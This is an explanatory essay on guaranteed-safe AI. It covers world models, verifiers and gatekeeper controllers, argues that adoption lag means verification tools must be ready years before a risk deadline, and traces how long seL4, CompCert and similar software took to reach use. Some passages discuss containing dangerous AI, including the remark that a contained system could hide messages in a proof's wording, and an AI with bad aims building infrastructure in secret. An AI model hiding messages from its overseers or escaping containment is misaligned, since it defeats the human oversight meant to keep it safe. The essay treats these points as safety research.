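# Adoption lag and the deadline for guaranteed-safe AI tools

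## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what its tools are for

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which engineers provide a checkable, quantitative guarantee of how an AI system will behave. The guarantee holds relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a written statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The approach borrows from formal verification, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program or chip meets its specification in every case the proof's assumptions cover. The name and definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers. Its first author, David Dalrymple, was then a programme director at ARIA, a British research-funding agency.

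The usual alternative is testing. A developer puts a finite set of questions to a model and counts the unsafe answers, or pays skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can reveal a danger, but they provide little evidence about inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months. Users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

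### World model, specification, verifier

By their definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it. They say the world model should cover every future effect of the system relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

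Suppose a small island has a power station, some rooftop solar panels and a large battery, and the grid company wants an AI system to decide when the battery charges and discharges. The frequency of the current has to stay near 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, equipment disconnects and the island loses power.

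The world model is the engineers' mathematical description of this grid. Part of it is physics. The frequency f changes at the rate df/dt = f·ΔP / 2E, where ΔP is supply minus demand and E is the kinetic energy in the spinning machines. If E is 2,000 megawatt-seconds and the grid loses its largest generator, which supplies 10 megawatts, the frequency falls by about an eighth of a hertz per second and is half a hertz too low after roughly four seconds. Other parts are statistical, such as how often the generator fails and how quickly a cloud cuts the solar output. Nobody has a defensible probability for some things, above all human behaviour. In those cases the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to hold for each one.

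The safety specification might require that the chance of the grid's frequency leaving the 49.5 to 50.5 hertz band be below one in a thousand per year. This is a requirement on what happens in the grid. A requirement on the AI's outputs alone would be easier to check, but nobody can tell whether an output is safe without using the world model to work out its effect on the frequency.

The verifier is the program that computes whether the AI system meets the requirement in the modelled grid. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to read. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, much of which they would leave to AI. Checking a finished proof is far easier, and a few hundred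 lines of human-written code can do it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

The appendix to their paper puts this in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. A world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permitted set. On the island, ψ is the yearly chance of leaving the frequency band, and the permitted set is all values below 0.001.

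Guaranteed-safe tools are the software people use to build and audit all this: modelling languages, proof checkers, verifiers, and the interfaces engineers use to read and correct the models. Designing the languages is itself a research problem, because epidemiologists, civil engineers and electrical engineers write their models in different mathematical frameworks. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple estimated that between 12 and 20 of these frameworks need a common language.

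### The gatekeeper

The AI that runs the battery may be a large neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. Proving in advance that it acts well in every possible state of the grid is usually infeasible, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The alternative is to check each action as it comes up. The design Dalrymple described in the interview has a main controller (the opaque network), a much smaller backup controller designed only to preserve safety, and a gatekeeper that selects which one acts.

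The central idea is a recoverable state, one from which the backup controller can, with very high probability, keep the specification satisfied. Suppose the island has a standby generator that takes fifteen minutes to start. If the main generator fails, the battery has to supply 10 megawatts for those fifteen minutes, which takes 2.5 megawatt-hours. A state with the frequency near 50 hertz and at least that much charge is recoverable. With less charge, the lights may still be on, but they would go out if the main generator failed.

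In each time step, say each second, the following happens:

1. The main controller proposes an action, for example to go on discharging at full power because the evening price is high.
2. The verifier uses the world model to compute an upper bound on the chance that this action takes the grid out of the set of recoverable states.
3. If the bound is below a fixed limit δ, the gatekeeper lets the action through.
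4. If it is not, the backup controller takes over, ends the sale and holds the frequency.

With 2.501 megawatt-hours left, one more second at 10 megawatts would bring the charge to about 2.498, so the gatekeeper blocks it. The guarantee costs the company some revenue on an evening when the generator would probably have run without trouble.

This protects the grid over a year, and not only over the next second, by induction. The grid starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is recoverable at step n. If the gatekeeper passes the proposed action, the verifier has shown that the grid will still be recoverable at step n + 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. If the gatekeeper blocks the action, the backup controller acts instead, and the engineers can hold its probability of leaving the grid unrecoverable to δ as well. The same argument applies at each later step, so the grid stays recoverable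 throughout N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^N, which is never less than 1 − Nδ.

The gatekeeper checks each action before it happens, so when it blocks one, the grid is still in a state from which the backup can cope. An alarm that went off after the charge had dropped too low would be useless. The individual checks have to run during operation, but engineers can prove the induction before the system goes live. They never establish, and don't need to establish, that the main controller is safe by itself.

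But the limit δ has to be very small. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a yearly risk of one in a thousand allows only about three in a hundred billion for each one-second step. Ordinary testing could never confirm so small a risk. It can only be calculated from a model, so its reliability depends mostly on how good the model is.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the island applies only to the engineers' model of it. If the model omits the fact that rooftop solar panels all disconnect when the frequency dips, the certificate remains mathematically valid, but the lights still go out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how the risk of model error accumulates. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε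 is one in a million and there is a step every second, the assured probability is about 92 percent after a day and about 7 percent after thirty days. These are lower bounds, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident, but the guarantee doesn't assure anything higher.

The specification can also be wrong. The requirement on the island covers frequency but not the temperature of the battery cells, so a controller could satisfy it perfectly while overheating the battery. An AI that optimises hard makes this worse, because it will tend to find cases where the written requirement differs from what people actually want. Dalrymple proposes having language models search for courses of events that meet the specification but would distress people, and showing these to the humans who wrote it. That should catch some omissions, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues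 also acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips.

They propose a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and switches to the backup when the two diverge. They also propose deploying a system for a limited time only and verifying it again before each renewal, which keeps n small in the formula above.

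Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, that every approach to safety rests on some assumptions about the world, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The last reply seems the weakest, because an accurate model might exist inside a capable AI and still be unreadable to the people who have to audit it. The difficulty shows in an earlier, more ambitious version of the plan, which Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a text Dalrymple proofread. That version called for a model spanning much of human knowledge, and Kolly and Segerie point out that most of this knowledge is not in computable form.

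The later plan is restricted to narrow, well-defined uses, where good models are much more plausible. But a guarantee for one system does not apply to another. A neighbouring island has different machines, a different largest generator and a standby unit that behaves differently in cold weather. The frequency equation, the proof checker and perhaps most of the code can be reused there, but the model needs new numbers and a new judgement that nothing important is missing. Dalrymple (2024) says in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the ARIA programme, that teams of humans must audit the models, since the whole certification depends on them. He pictures something like code review at a large software company, where several people sign off each small piece.

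Dalrymple and colleagues expect costs to fall with use, because checking a new AI system should be cheap once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist. This is convincing for a second AI system on the same island, but less so for a second island, where somebody who knows the site still has to measure it and vouch for the result. AI may widen the difference between these cases. Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit with care. That work takes time and has to be repeated at every site, which is one reason the tools can be ready years before they protect anyone.

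### Ending the acute risk period

Dalrymple's purpose went well beyond batteries. Kolly and Segerie report that his earlier plan was to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The acute risk period is the time when advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe and adequate defences are not yet in place. The tools were supposed to contribute to this plan in two ways.

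One purpose was to make powerful AI useful under guarantees, so that companies and governments would have less reason to run it without them. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that he expected a "critical period" in which AI systems are too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but people who try can still contain them. His median guess was that it would last six or seven years, though he stressed how uncertain this was. During that time, operators would keep the system inside verified hardware and software and give it only formally stated problems. It would return a solution with a proof, and a checker inside the container would verify the proof. Only the solution would come out, because the system could hide messages in the wording of a proof. The solutions would be special-purpose controllers, each with its own gatekeeper, for jobs such as balancing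 a grid or manufacturing antibodies. Dalrymple conceded that this covers a minority of economically valuable work and doesn't produce chatbots or general remote workers. He thought these uses could be enough to make waiting attractive, and supported this with a game-theoretic model.

The other way was to harden the world against AI systems that nobody has contained. Formally verified software without exploitable bugs would deprive an attacking AI of its easiest targets. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is helping more and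 more people mount sophisticated attacks.

These two uses depend on different people. Making AI useful under guarantees reduces the danger only if the developers of the most powerful systems choose to work that way. A verified firewall works against any developer's AI without that developer's cooperation, but only if the water company has installed it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body modelled on ARPA, the American agency that later became DARPA. Its programme for these tools has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Nora Ammann now directs it, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor. It aims to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model and verify critical software and physical infrastructure,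 starting with cybersecurity. The original plan centred on demonstrating the gatekeeper, but it changed after AI advanced faster than the programme's founders had expected. ARIA awards grants and has no regulatory role, so others will have to certify and install what the programme produces. Ammann expects a wider community to build the most consequential applications after the programme has ended.

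## The argument from adoption lag, premise by premise

When ARIA's programme ends, a water company that wants a verified firewall will still have to find a supplier, satisfy its regulator and fit the equipment at every pumping station. The argument from adoption lag is that anyone who wants the firewall to protect people by a given date has to finish the tools years earlier, to leave time for these steps.

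1. Guaranteed-safe tools protect people only while somebody is using them.
2. They bring a risk down to an acceptable level only when a certain share of the relevant systems uses them. This share is the coverage.
3. Most of the steps towards coverage can start only after the readiness date, when an outside organisation could begin to certify and install a product made with the tools.
4. Those steps take years. The time they take together is the adoption lag.
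5. So if people need the coverage before some deadline event, the tools must be ready before that event by at least the whole adoption lag.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. People can still dispute whether each premise is true, and for which users of the tools.

### Where the premises come from

No work discussed here contains the whole argument. The list above combines parts that different people have stated, mostly while arguing about something else.

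Dalrymple came close to the first premise in the ARIA programme's first thesis, where he wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute" for less safe ones. He also raised the objection that even if engineers could train AI systems with proofs, "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. He devoted one of the programme's three technical areas to answering it by getting an organisation to keep a verified system in real operation. But this objection is about willingness, and the argument from adoption lag would apply even if every water company in Britain wanted the firewall tomorrow.

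On the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that shorter timelines to societal change from AI mean "we need to make an impact sooner". He gave this as a reason for turning to information technology, where feedback comes faster. Kolly and Segerie had already objected that his earlier plan could fail quickly if somebody developed general AI sooner than expected.

In January 2026 Dalrymple gave the Guardian a gloomier assessment, which Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* and NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* reported. He said that governments shouldn't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science to make them reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time", given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides, which might still be possible in time. He thought it realistic that within five years machines would do most economically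 valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people.

Dalrymple was talking here about when the science would be finished, and in the published quotations he doesn't discuss how long a finished tool takes to reach a pumping station. Anyone who accepts his view and adds an adoption lag of even a few years ends up more pessimistic than he was. The lag also applies to his second-best option, because operators have to install defences against the downsides.

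The first premise has an exception, and Dalrymple's original plan relied on it. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. In his model, this agreement could be stable, meaning that no player would gain by leaving while the others stayed. This required that the players believe a defence against rogue AI was achievable in less than 15 years, and that guaranteed-safe AI yield more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. Tools that hardly anyone had installed could then have protected people by changing what the players would agree to. Such an agreement would postpone the deadline but not shorten the adoption lag.

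By May 2026 Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she redirected the programme towards making society more resilient. She still hopes working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is possible, but she expects this to happen gradually. So the first premise fits the programme better now than it did in 2024.

The third premise is limited to "most" of the work because some of it can start before the tools are ready. After outside feedback, Dalrymple moved the first call for applications forward from last place to second, so that future users' needs could influence the design. One of the resulting teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Without the change, these interviews would have had to wait for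 a finished toolkit. But a regulator can't approve a product that doesn't exist yet. According to its programme page, ARIA has also dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, where software controls physical equipment, though it is letting the existing projects finish. Its new call is for teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. That is probably sensible if time is short, but it leaves more of the preparation in factories and grid control rooms until after the readiness date.

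The fourth premise is empirical, and whether it holds may vary a lot between products. Ammann lists how verified products come into operational use among her programme's open questions. One difficulty she describes is that a proof is useful only to people willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof someone else produced needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually being installed.

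### The inequality

Let R be the readiness date, L the adoption lag and D the deadline. The tools arrive in time if

R + L ≤ D.

The slack is S = D − R − L. If a toolkit is ready in 2028 and operators need six years to install its products, a 2033 deadline leaves a slack of 2033 − 2028 − 6 = −1. Coverage comes a year late, even though the researchers finished five years before the deadline. Finishing a year sooner, installing a year faster or delaying the danger by a year would each add a year of slack.

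Cryptographers use a similar sum, called Mosca's inequality after the mathematician Michele Mosca, to plan for quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption in common use. Let x be the number of years some data must stay secret, y the number needed to replace the encryption, and z the number until somebody has a quantum computer that can break it. If x + y > z, the owner of the data already has a problem. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and such a computer is 25 years away. The records it encrypts just before the replacement must stay secret until year 28, but an attacker who has copied them can read them in year 25.

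The term x is there because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Without x, the condition for trouble is y > z. If y also includes the wait until the new encryption is ready, that condition is the same as negative slack. A firewall has no exact counterpart to x, because one installed shortly before an attack works as well as one installed years earlier. The closest equivalent is an intruder who enters the control network early and stays hidden. The lag is then longer, because the company also has to find and remove the intruder.

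The AI case is harder in two further ways. Cryptographers can define event z quite precisely as the arrival of a machine that breaks certain named algorithms. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the choice of deadline event can move D by many years. Also, replacements for the threatened encryption algorithms already exist, so R is in the past for cryptography, while for most guaranteed-safe tools it is still an estimate.

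### An illustration with three lags and three deadlines

Nobody knows L or D, so it's useful to ask how likely the slack is to be positive. Suppose the tools are ready in 2028, the lag L is 2, 6 or 10 years, and the deadline D is 2029, 2033 or 2045, with each value equally likely. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table shows the slack in years.

| Adoption lag | Deadline 2029 | Deadline 2033 | Deadline 2045 |
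|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (coverage in 2030) | −1 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 years (coverage in 2034) | −5 | −1 | 11 |
| 10 years (coverage in 2038) | −9 | −5 | 7 |

If the lag and the deadline are independent, all nine cases are equally likely and the tools are in time in four of them. The average slack is still positive, at about 1.7 years, so a planner who compared only the average lag with the average deadline would conclude that there was time to spare, even though the tools are late in five of the nine cases. The average is positive because the tools are years early in the 2045 column, which does not help if the deadline is 2029.

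However, the lag and the deadline are probably not independent. Fast progress in AI could make the danger arrive sooner and also help engineers write proofs and adapt old software, and visible danger might make buyers hurry. Suppose the 2-year lag always goes with the 2029 deadline, the 6-year lag with 2033 and the 10-year lag with 2045. Then only the three cases on the table's diagonal are possible, and the tools are in time in one of them.

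Quick adoption in an emergency lowers the chances from four in nine to one in three because the independent version includes some lucky combinations, such as a 2-year lag with a 2045 deadline. When lags and deadlines are linked, adoption is quick only when the deadline is close, and in this example it is still slightly too slow. The two failures each miss by only one year.

This is why an earlier start makes such a big difference. If the tools are ready in 2026, every figure in the table rises by two. They are then in time in six cases out of nine if lag and deadline are independent, and in all three cases if short lags go with early deadlines. The longest lag could instead come with the earliest deadline, for instance if a crisis overwhelms the certifiers. The tools would then be in time in one case out of three if ready in 2028, and in two out of three if ready in 2026.

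These fractions depend on the invented numbers. If the shortest lag had been one year instead of two, the 2028 tools would just have met the 2029 deadline. But the example does show that a planner needs some idea of how the lag and the deadline vary together, as well as an estimate of each.

### Who has to adopt the tools

So far the lag has meant the time until "enough" systems use the tools, but how many are enough depends on who the users are and what they want protection from. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the most demanding answer in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Another commenter had objected that securing existing infrastructure wouldn't be enough, because an AI with bad aims could build its own in secret, underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He said he has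 designs for a final state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but they require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure. He suggested that networks of verified sensors might help governments enforce treaties against hidden AI, and he expected the greatest risk in the years before such a system was complete. If the tools must cover all of the world's AI, the lag lasts until the last holdout adopts them, which may never happen.

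Most proposals ask for much less. Three kinds of adopter have quite different needs.

The first are AI laboratories that want to guard their own systems. Only a few of them build the most capable models. They employ the engineers who would install the tools, and they may not need an outside certifier's permission to use verified software internally. Their lag could plausibly be months instead of years, so the fourth premise is weakest for them.

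The second premise is different because nearly all the leading laboratories would have to take part. A laboratory that secures its own servers protects its own models, but thieves can go to a competitor, and a gatekeeper in one company does nothing about a dangerous system in another. The main obstacle is whether the laboratories are willing. Kolly and Segerie thought the earlier plan would require the major laboratories to stop developing larger models for at least a year. The later plan still relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA's programme page now describes that hypothesis as falsified. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computers can run it without a gatekeeper, so safety would depend on many unknown adopters rather than a few quick ones.

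Laboratories may well adopt the tools quickly to train their models. Dalrymple told ARIA that they were eager for hard new training tasks, and that writing code with a machine-checked proof would be one. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to cover every case. Such training could improve later tools, but it doesn't amount to coverage, because a laboratory could train on the toolkit every day and still release a model with no guarantee.

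The argument is much stronger for infrastructure operators, who want to keep attackers out. There are many of them, their equipment differs, and an attacker can choose the easiest target. Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which older systems, which weren't designed for verification, remain open to attack.

Suppose a national grid has 50 operators, and an attacker who gets into any one of them can black out the whole country. If each operator has a 95 percent chance of installing its defences in time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. For five laboratories the same calculation gives 77 percent. The country also stays vulnerable until the slowest operator has installed its defences, which can take far longer than the average.

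Some infrastructure isn't connected like this. If a hundred towns have separate waterworks and ninety of them install the firewall, people in those ninety towns are safer, whatever happens in the other ten. Missing the deadline by a year then leaves some towns unprotected for a year. The inequality is too strict for this case, since it counts 90 percent coverage as failure if the target was 100. But the benefit isn't quite proportional to the number of installations, because attackers who fail in the ninety towns will probably turn to the remaining ten.

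Adoption lag is least serious for firms that want certified AI controllers. The island's grid company benefits from its gatekeeper from the first day, even if no other island has one. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour firms with a strong motive of this sort. He looked for fields where unreliability already holds automation back, where an existing controller provides a basis for comparison, and where mastering the problem at scale could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. No minimum level of coverage is needed, and a controller bought in 2040 is still worth having. Each firm loses some years of benefit to the lag, but the purchase never becomes pointless unless competitors have meanwhile installed ordinary AI that is too expensive to replace.

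If the controllers are also supposed to make waiting attractive, they again have to meet a threshold, which in Dalrymple's model is more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value. One battery on one island contributes almost nothing to that. A large part of the economy would have to buy certified controllers while the players were still willing to wait, so the whole adoption lag would matter again.

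### Whether the tools can ever be ready

All this assumes that the tools will be ready at some point. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that tools for most of the serious threats won't be ready in the near term, because nobody can model the physical world well enough. If he is right, the argument from adoption lag is still valid, but the length of the lag hardly matters, because there would be no tools to adopt against most of these threats in the near term.

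Dickson starts from the premise that proofs concern symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification program called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to computer programming and software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

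Biology is far harder to model. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, the most researchers could simulate was about 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a multi-year project at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data from mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biological knowledge that such proofs require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

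One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. A commenter on his post points out that they wrote about DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of known pathogens without simulating a human body. This reply seems right, but the narrower guarantee also protects against less, because a list of known pathogens may not stop a new virus, which is the case Dickson worries about most.

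Dalrymple's answer to this kind of problem is to choose cautious requirements that are easy to state. In an example that Kolly and Segerie report, you can be confident that music won't damage your hearing if it stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. Where such a limit exists, engineers can avoid a lot of modelling. It's much harder to think of a similar limit for misinformation, another of Dickson's examples, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

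Dickson also writes as if advocates of guaranteed-safe AI were promising failure rates of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, like the one on the island. But Dickson's underlying complaint still holds, because the bound comes from a model, and he can fairly say that engineers would call it an estimate.

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote one of the two papers that Dickson criticises. Omohundro is more optimistic about models. He says that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models backed by experiments. Another commenter objected that engineers' approximations are local and rest on measurements. He said that a highly educated person who had never seen water freeze couldn't predict from quantum field theory alone how it freezes under pressure.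 He added that engineers usually overbuild things to suppress the effects they can't model.

The argument about fundamental physics seems irrelevant to a power grid, because engineers need a measured model and a defensible limit on its errors, not a derivation of a generator from particle physics. The remark about overbuilding is more troubling. If large safety margins have been hiding gaps in today's models, an AI controller that saves money by trimming those margins could expose the gaps.

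Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a fortune, so examples would already exist if such proofs were remotely practical. Omohundro answers that formal verification has been so laborious that people have attempted it only when the stakes were high, and that AI is about to make it easy. Tegmark described a small step in that direction in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group had a program examine a neural network that had learned to add, write out the algorithm as ordinary code, and prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. But that proof covers only arithmetic. Easier proofs weaken Dickson's argument about software but leave it largely intact for drones, where the hard part is describing the wind, the trees and the people below.

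Dickson's fourth limitation is about timing. He accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but expects it to help decisively with models only when it is far more able than people, which would be too late. He thinks an AI at the level of a human expert wouldn't be enough, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. This last step is weak, because a thousand times as many hours of expert work could achieve a great deal, at least where the obstacle is thinking. They would help less with physical work such as scanning a brain or measuring a pump, which takes time however clever the scientists are.

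The worry about order is still sound. Suppose the tools become ready only when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and the danger begins at or below that level. Then R is no earlier than D, and the slack is −L at best. Kolly and Segerie made a similar criticism of Dalrymple's earlier plan, which needed systems very close to general AI to build its world model. Faster progress doesn't help, because it brings both dates forward. To avoid the problem, researchers need either tools that work with AI that isn't yet dangerous, or a deadline event that comes well after AI first becomes useful for modelling. Dalrymple told ARIA that he expected many of the abilities his programme had planned to develop to appear soon by default. R may therefore come earlier, but the same trend made him want results sooner.

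Dickson's fifth limitation is the difficulty of checking that a physical machine matches its proof. For example, someone who receives a DNA synthesiser with a certificate can't easily tell whether it has manufacturing defects or allows hidden access. He concludes that the guarantees will need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann raises the same difficulty as a research problem and hopes that techniques from supply-chain security and cryptography will help. Inspectors have to visit sites and examine machines, so inspection is part of the adoption lag, though it doesn't make the tools impossible.

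Different kinds of guarantee will probably be ready at different times. A critic of Omohundro in the LessWrong comments thinks existing techniques could be extended to prove that a program behaves as its designers want, even under attack, although this goes beyond current practice. But he knows of no technique that comes close to proving that the program can't harm anything else. That proof would have to cover every system the program might meet, such as an old database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug that an innocent-looking series of requests could trigger.

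Omohundro replied to a related question that he was mainly trying to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, which is easier than guaranteeing that a general-purpose AI won't harm the outside world. DARPA's HACMS programme offers some support for this. Ammann notes that its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, although the effort of proof scaled poorly with the size of the software. So the tools may be ready first for the water companies, which are numerous and slow to install anything. The few laboratories that could move quickly need the harder guarantee, and nobody can yet say when it will be ready.

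## How long verified software has taken to reach use

A few verified programs are now old enough to test the premise that adoption takes years. Four dates matter for each: when the proof was finished, when somebody first used the program for a real job, when somebody first sold it or got it certified, and when it came into wide use. The date of the proof is usually exact, but the date of wide use is often a matter of opinion or still in the future.

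### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs can use the computer's memory and devices. Engineers use it to run several programs on one computer in sealed partitions, so that an intruder who takes over one program can't reach the others. According to seL4's *History*, the project started in 2004, and the researchers closed the last gap in the proof on 29 July 2009. They had shown that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires.

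The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified, and its proof has 200,000 hand-written lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that developed it. The work took about 25 person-years. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that employed the researchers, attributed 12 person-years to verifying the kernel and 10 to mathematical frameworks, and estimated that repeating the verification would take six person-years. Testing had found 16 bugs, and the verification found about 460 more, roughly 300 of them in the design and the specification.

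NICTA put the cost at $6 million, or about $700 per line, and compared it with $87 million for a conventional evaluation at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. NICTA had an obvious interest in that comparison. Later users didn't have to repeat the proof, so the effort it took doesn't explain well why they were slow to appear.

The seL4 kernel first ran on a helicopter's computer in March 2014 and first flew in July 2015, according to the log in Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. By 2018 it had some users in aerospace. The earliest mass production with a clear date began in September 2024, fifteen years after the proof, when the Chinese carmaker NIO put an operating system based on seL4 into its ONVO L60.

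NIO needed only about three of those years. Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, reports that two or three people began with a prototype in 2021–22 and that the team grew to about 40. A microkernel does little by itself, so NIO's engineers had to write the services that manage processes, files, devices and networks. They also added monitoring tools and the standard interface that ordinary programs use. Qu describes a continuing shortage of developers who know microkernels. In October 2024 NIO still listed safety certification of the core services among its future plans.

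The longest step was the wait of about twelve years before NIO started. The seL4 project says that proprietary licensing hindered adoption until July 2014, when the code and proofs became open source. That accounts for five of the twelve years. The missing services probably account for much of the rest, since any earlier customer would have had to write them too. The choice of chip also mattered, because the original proof held only for 32-bit Arm processors. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the kernel's developers, lists seven processor architectures on which seL4 ran by 2018. The whole chain of proofs was up to date for only one of them, so a company using a different chip could have the code but only part of the guarantee.

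CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave exactly as the C code prescribes. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French computing institute, needed only three person-years for 42,000 lines of program and proof. They suggest two reasons why this took so much less work than the seL4 microkernel. One sentence can state what a correct compiler does, but a kernel's specification is long. A compiler also works in separate passes that can each be proved correct separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend closely on each other.

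The CompCert project released its compiler to the public in March 2008. Three years later, John Regehr reported that a program that tests compilers with random code had found 325 bugs in various C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in parts that its proof didn't cover. Six years of processor time spent testing it revealed none of the middle-stage errors that every other compiler had. So by 2011, buyers had public, independent evidence that the proof made a difference.

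The verified compiler CompCert took years to reach industrial use. INRIA licensed it to the German company AbsInt for commercial sale in 2014, when AbsInt says it reached "market-ready maturity". In 2017 the engine maker MTU qualified it for a nuclear energy project, which meant showing, under the applicable standards, that the compiler could be trusted for the job. CompCert first received certification credit for aircraft software in early 2026, for a computer on the ATR 42/72 regional airliners, fourteen years after Leroy and others published work on compiling flight-control software with it.

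The delay in aviation came mainly from certification. As AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains, applicants can now use the compiler's proof to replace some tests of the finished machine code. AbsInt first had to assemble the qualification evidence, with guidance from Airbus.

MTU had a different reason to wait. It already had a compiler with a long record of reliable use. According to AbsInt's *User story*, when the supplier stops normal support for such a compiler, the customer has to pay for checks on the old version or qualify a newer one at considerable expense. MTU switched to CompCert only when keeping its old compiler had become expensive, although the better tool had been available for years. AbsInt sells CompCert and will have chosen a story that suits it, but the timing is plausible.

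### Driverless trains and web browsers

Some verified software has reached use sooner. In the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed, engineers refine an abstract specification into a program in steps, proving each time that the new version agrees with the previous one. Matra Transport used it to write about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code for Line 14, a new driverless metro line in Paris that opened in October 1998. The proof, approval and first use came close together because the operator, RATP, couldn't carry passengers until the safety software was approved.

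RATP had also had time to get used to formal proofs, since it had put a train-control system that used them into service on the suburban line RER A in 1989. Line 14 was new, so RATP had no old equipment to replace or work around.

B spread slowly after that. Siemens, which took over Matra's railway business, used it for an airport shuttle at Roissy that opened in 2007, and again when RATP converted Line 1 to driverless trains, a job finished in 2012. Line 1 was the second Paris metro line to use B, fourteen years after the first. Each line is a large construction project with its own layout, and operators seldom replace signalling that works.

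The quickest case is HACL*, a library of cryptographic routines by researchers at INRIA and Microsoft. They proved that the routines compute the right results, make no memory errors, and don't let secret data influence which instructions run or which memory addresses they read. The main paper came out in 2017. In November of that year Mozilla shipped one of the routines, Curve25519, in Firefox 57. A browser and a website use it to agree on a secret key.

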